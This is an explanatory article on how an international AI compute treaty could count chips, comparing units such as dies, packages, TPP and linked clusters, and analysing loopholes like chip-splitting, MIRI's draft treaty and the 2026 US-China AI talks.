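By its 2026 GTC conference, NVIDIA had gone back to counting packages and calling the NVL144 rack an NVL72. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* attributes the reversal to the NVL144 name's break with earlier names. The rack had 72 packages and 144 compute dies under both names.

There is no sign that NVIDIA had a legal reason for either change. But a treaty that limited a country to 1,000 "GPUs" by the manufacturer's count would have allowed 1,000 Rubin packages under one naming scheme and 500 under the other. Sales figures have the same problem, because a million GPUs could mean a million packages or half a million.

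A treaty that counts dies would also have to specify which dies count. Hashrate Index describes a 40-rack Rubin system with 1,152 GPUs and about 20,000 dies. The GPUs contain only 2,304 compute dies, so the larger figure must include other silicon, such as processors and network chips.

### How the units compare

A compute treaty needs a unit that gives the same count when a chip is split, that an inspector can check, and that treats different countries' hardware alike.

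| Unit | Does splitting change the count? | Can an inspector check it? | Does it treat different hardware alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Only if the maker divides the die itself | Needs design records or a look inside the package | No: a B300 die has five times the TPP of a Huawei 910C die |
| Package | Yes | Easily, by counting and recording serial numbers | No: the gap is also about fivefold |
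| Board | Yes, unless the pieces share a board | Easily | No: boards carry different numbers of packages |
| Tightly linked group | No, if its total performance counts | Partly, since links can change | Depends on the bandwidth that defines a group |
| Cluster | No, if its total performance counts | Easily for large sites, with difficulty for small ones | Yes, if its total performance counts |
| Operations per second | No | From the model number, with performance tests | Mostly, but number formats matter |
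| Logic die area | Hardly | At the foundry, by measuring dies | No: it favours newer processes |
| Electrical power | Slightly | With a meter, or from outside for large sites | No: it favours efficient chips |

Switching off blocks, as NVIDIA did with the H20, lowers a chip's performance but not its die area, so nobody can lower a count based on area with a change that a customer might later reverse. But some countries get far more computing power from the same area. The B300 has about 37.5 TPP per square millimetre and Biren's BR100 has 15.3, so with equal allowances of silicon, the owner of B300s would have almost two and a half times as much computing power.

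A limit on electrical power would have a similar bias. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Based on its 8-bit training figure, each has a TPP of about 140,000, for a site total of 5.6 billion. A server with eight H200s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run about 78,000 H200s, with a total TPP of 1.2 billion. The H200 calculation leaves out cooling, so Rubin's real advantage is larger. China's chips are less efficient, so it would probably reject a limit on power alone.

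Power is more useful as a check on another count. Whatever the treaty's main unit is, a site that declares 1,000 B300s and draws 10 megawatts should have to explain why it uses far more power than those chips need.

Operations per second is the best single unit, but its reliability depends on whose figures the inspectors use. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that even repeated matrix multiplications on an H100 run more than 25% below the advertised peak rate used to calculate its total processing performance (TPP). They expected export quotas to make NVIDIA and AMD advertise lower figures. A treaty would create the same incentive, so inspectors would need to run their own standard test.

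A treaty can also count more than one thing. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Putting more warheads on each missile didn't raise the warhead limit. A compute treaty could likewise limit total TPP and require a register of packages, which inspectors can count by hand.

### Why a total needs a floor

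Almost every modern device can do some AI arithmetic. A phone that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320, so a billion such phones would have a total of 320 billion TPP. That equals the total for 20 million H100s, or about three quarters of the US output that Adamson and colleagues expected for 2026. A total that included phones would be a poor measure of a country's ability to train large models, and inspectors couldn't verify it.

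So a treaty has to leave small items out, and that makes splitting worthwhile again. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had this problem. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and other capital ships, but most warships of up to 10,000 tons fell outside those totals, and the major navies built many cruisers at or near that size.

The closest precedent for limiting total compute is the US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which BIS has since rescinded. It placed few restrictions on the United States and 18 close allies, and effectively barred countries under a US arms embargo, including China, from buying AI chips. Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027, which Patel and colleagues put at 49,901 H100s or their equivalent in TPP. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

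The quota of about 790 million TPP allowed 13,166 B300-class packages or twice as many single-die packages, so splitting a B300 in two did not increase the total computing power allowed. A quota of 49,901 packages would have allowed almost four times as much computing power once B300s were available.

But a lot of hardware didn't count toward the quota. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without using any of the country's quota. Ten customers buying the maximum for three years would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the whole quota. BIS also didn't count purchases by companies it had vetted, and it let these countries buy gaming chips freely.

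The rule left another gap because it placed no new controls on chips below 3A090.a. A country could have bought 334,000 H20s, with a combined TPP equal to its quota, and still had the full quota available. It could have done the same with H100s cut into ten pieces, each just below the 1,600 TPP floor.

### A draft treaty that counts linked chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the minimum threshold to groups of chips instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans until it can be made safe. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban the largest training runs and put most AI chips under international monitoring.

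The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. A "covered chip cluster" is a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more memory than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second in total
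- they "are networked to perform workloads together"

Countries would have to keep every covered cluster in a declared site that inspectors can visit.

This definition handles split chips well. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 253,184 TPP, so an owner could keep four B300s, totaling 240,000 TPP, outside the monitored sites, or eight single-die packages with the same total. An H100 split into ten pieces would also count in full, because the draft sets no minimum for individual chips.

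Owners could still try to split the 1,000 B300s from the earlier example, which equal about 3,800 H100s, across 250 unmonitored sites with four packages each. The draft forbids a country to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to get around the definition, but inspectors would have to find the sites to enforce this. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centres of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

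The draft treaty sets its floor at 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take on them. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, they would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which a training run would need approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level that the draft bans. Sixteen H100s would also have cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. If the floor proved too high, the treaty's technical body could lower it, for instance to eight.

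The memory limit restricts some countries' hardware more than others'. Ten of Huawei's 910C packages, each with 128 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of about 12,100, reach the memory limit with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Four B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, stay within both limits and have the computing power of about 15 H100s. An American owner could therefore keep about twice as much computing power unmonitored as a Chinese owner.

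American negotiators, for their part, might object to how the draft handles number formats. Its two definitions of an H100-equivalent agree for the H100 but not for newer chips. If NVIDIA's published rates for Rubin are all dense, one Rubin package equals 4.0 H100s at 16 bits. By TPP, it equals 8.8 at its 8-bit training rate and 12.6 at its 4-bit rate for running models. The draft doesn't specify which figure takes priority, and the choice could triple a country's declared stock.

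Other parts of the draft would help against tricks that US export rules have struggled with. Monitoring of new chips would start when the factory makes the dies and continue through packaging and installation, so a customer couldn't hide the final package from the foundry. Broken chips would keep counting until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. The salvage rule would address the fear that Chinese firms might take Biren's packages apart and join the dies in pairs.

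Under the rules on sales, countries would make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, to stop people from assembling clusters out of loose chips. But if that floor applies to each chip, quarter-size H100s would escape it, and if it applies to each sale, a buyer could place several small orders. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale but thought few loose chips would remain once countries had declared their clusters. That seems reasonable for existing hardware, but less so for a product designed to stay under the floor.

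### Limiting which chips can be joined

Another approach is to build chips that can't form a large cluster. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for hardware features that could justify exempting chips from 3A090 and 4A090. One idea was to make chips in a "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions. In one, the maker assigns each chip to a pod, a group of chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to anything else. In the other, the hardware has an adjustable cap on the number of chips it can connect to, or on their total bandwidth.

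Scher and Thiergart apply the pod idea to treaties in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They want large training runs to take about 100 times as long as with fast links. Because developers usually spread training over thousands of chips, Scher and Thiergart think pods of around a hundred would be impractical for training but could still run finished models for customers.

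A limit on the number of chips in a pod has the same flaw as any package count, so it would work better if it were set in total processing performance (TPP).

Whether slow links between pods really prevent training depends on the method. Suppose 100 groups of 16 H100s try to train one model together, with links of 25 gigabits per second for each group. The model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each step uses 4 million tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

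6 × 70 billion × 4 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per step

At half their peak 8-bit speed, the 1,600 chips finish this in about 1.1 seconds. The groups then combine their results in a ring exchange. At 16 bits per parameter, each group has to send about 277 gigabytes, which takes 89 seconds. Training therefore takes about 85 times as long as it would with instant communication. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes 620 days instead of 7, only slightly less than the two years one group would need alone.

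However, if the groups could train separately and combine results only every 500 steps, the exchange would add less than 0.2 seconds per step, and the same run would take about 8.5 days. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues make this objection in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They think fixed sets offer modest benefits in the near term and may quickly become less effective as distributed training improves. Training with rare exchanges can produce a worse model or need more data, so the real saving would be smaller than in this example. Still, a treaty that relied only on slow links would depend on training software not improving much.

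This is also why limiting each group's memory is useful. Groups that rarely exchange results must each hold the whole model, so the memory limit restricts the model's size even if communication is no longer a problem. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes measuring the computation chips perform rather than the capacity a country owns. Hardware would report its use to national authorities and to an international agency, which would set the limits with the member countries. A training run of 10²⁴ operations is the same size on whole chips or half-size ones, so splitting the hardware would not change the count. But the agency's total would omit older chips without meters and new chips too small to need them.

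### The US-China talks

The United States and China haven't announced any unit for counting compute. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the follow-up talks as technical and said there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

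The talks have included discussion of a different kind of threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says the two governments would need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Such an agreement wouldn't require either side to reveal how many chips it has.

A treaty on chips looks unlikely any time soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. For now, which unit a treaty should count is a problem for researchers, though export quotas and data-centre limits already raise much of the same problem.

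### Writing a definition that resists splitting

A definition should start by adding up the performance of all the dies in a package. This is the easiest part, since the best reading of US law already does so. Splitting a chip into chiplets within a package then doesn't help it stay under the limit, and an inspector who knows the chip's model doesn't need to open the package.

The next step is to add up packages joined by links above a stated bandwidth. *RailX* gives about 1,300 gigabytes per second for each millimetre of a chip's edge inside a package and 128 outside it, even with advanced optics. A threshold between those levels would be easy to set, but it would count only what is already in one package. A lower threshold needs care because American and Chinese systems use very different links. The table uses bandwidth in each direction and the speeds that Hu and colleagues measured on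 Huawei's system.

| Packages count together above | NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GB/s | One group of 72, with 4.3 million TPP | 384 separate packages, with 12,100 TPP each |
| 120 GB/s | One group of 72, with 4.3 million TPP | One group of 384, with 4.7 million TPP |
| 3 GB/s (25 gigabits) | All racks on the same fast network | All racks on the same fast network |

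With the line at 500 GB/s, Huawei's slower links would exempt its system from the count because every package would fall below MIRI's floor of 16 H100-equivalents, even though the whole system has a slightly higher peak TPP than NVIDIA's rack. A line at 120 GB/s treats the two systems alike, but it is close enough to Huawei's 150 GB/s that a designer could get under it by slowing the links slightly, much as Biren did in 2022. MIRI's line of 25 gigabits per second is so far below both systems' link speeds that a maker would have to cripple the system to avoid it.

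An owner could also pass an inspection with the cables unplugged and connect them afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest cameras, cable inspections, sealed enclosures and records of which chips have communicated. A simpler rule would count the bandwidth that the ports can support, whether or not anyone has connected them. The 2022 US rule took a similar approach with the phrase "programmable to have". But a single accelerator on a laboratory bench might then count as part of a large group because it has the right connector.

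MIRI avoids some of this by counting all chips in the same place, linked or not. But its draft lists ordinary GPUs and the AI processors in phones as AI chips. An internet café with 64 gaming cards of 4,000 TPP each would exceed 16 H100-equivalents and become a covered cluster. An office tower with about 800 of the phones from the earlier example would too. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would almost certainly need to exempt small devices.

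An exemption based on TPP alone would make splitting worthwhile again. It would be safer to exempt a chip only if it has both a low TPP and slow external links. A phone processor would qualify, but a tenth of an H100 with the fast links it needs to work well with the other nine would not. The 2022 US rule covered only chips with both a high TPP and fast links, so a company could escape it by reducing either one.

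Gaming cards are harder to exempt. They use PCIe, which carries 64 GB/s in each direction on the H100, well above MIRI's threshold. If the exemption allowed PCIe, quarter-size H100s could use it too. In the earlier transformer example, they ran at about two-thirds of the whole chip's speed over such a link. Negotiators would have to accept that loophole or require registration of large collections of gaming cards. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives some reason to favour counting at the data centre. They think countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but see severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

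The last element is a clause against designs or arrangements meant to avoid the count. MIRI's ban on breaking up clusters is one example, but it applies to existing chips, not to new products designed to fit under an exemption. A broader clause would have to cover design as well, and governments would then argue about why a chip was designed the way it was. A company that started designing a small accelerator after a treaty was signed could give the same engineering reasons that Biren gave before the US limits existed.

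MIRI's draft has a process for disputes, but its Executive Council acts only by consensus and would initially consist of the United States and China. If the United States accused Huawei of splitting a design on purpose, China could block a decision, and the United States could do the same if China accused NVIDIA.

A clause based on effect would avoid most of these arguments. It could count any small chip that the maker sells with the links or software to work in a group above the floor, whatever the reason for the design. The old US rule on computer boards worked roughly this way. Companies that split their chips for ordinary reasons would lose little. The clause would mainly burden makers of small accelerators that customers rarely combine, who would have to register products that pose little risk.
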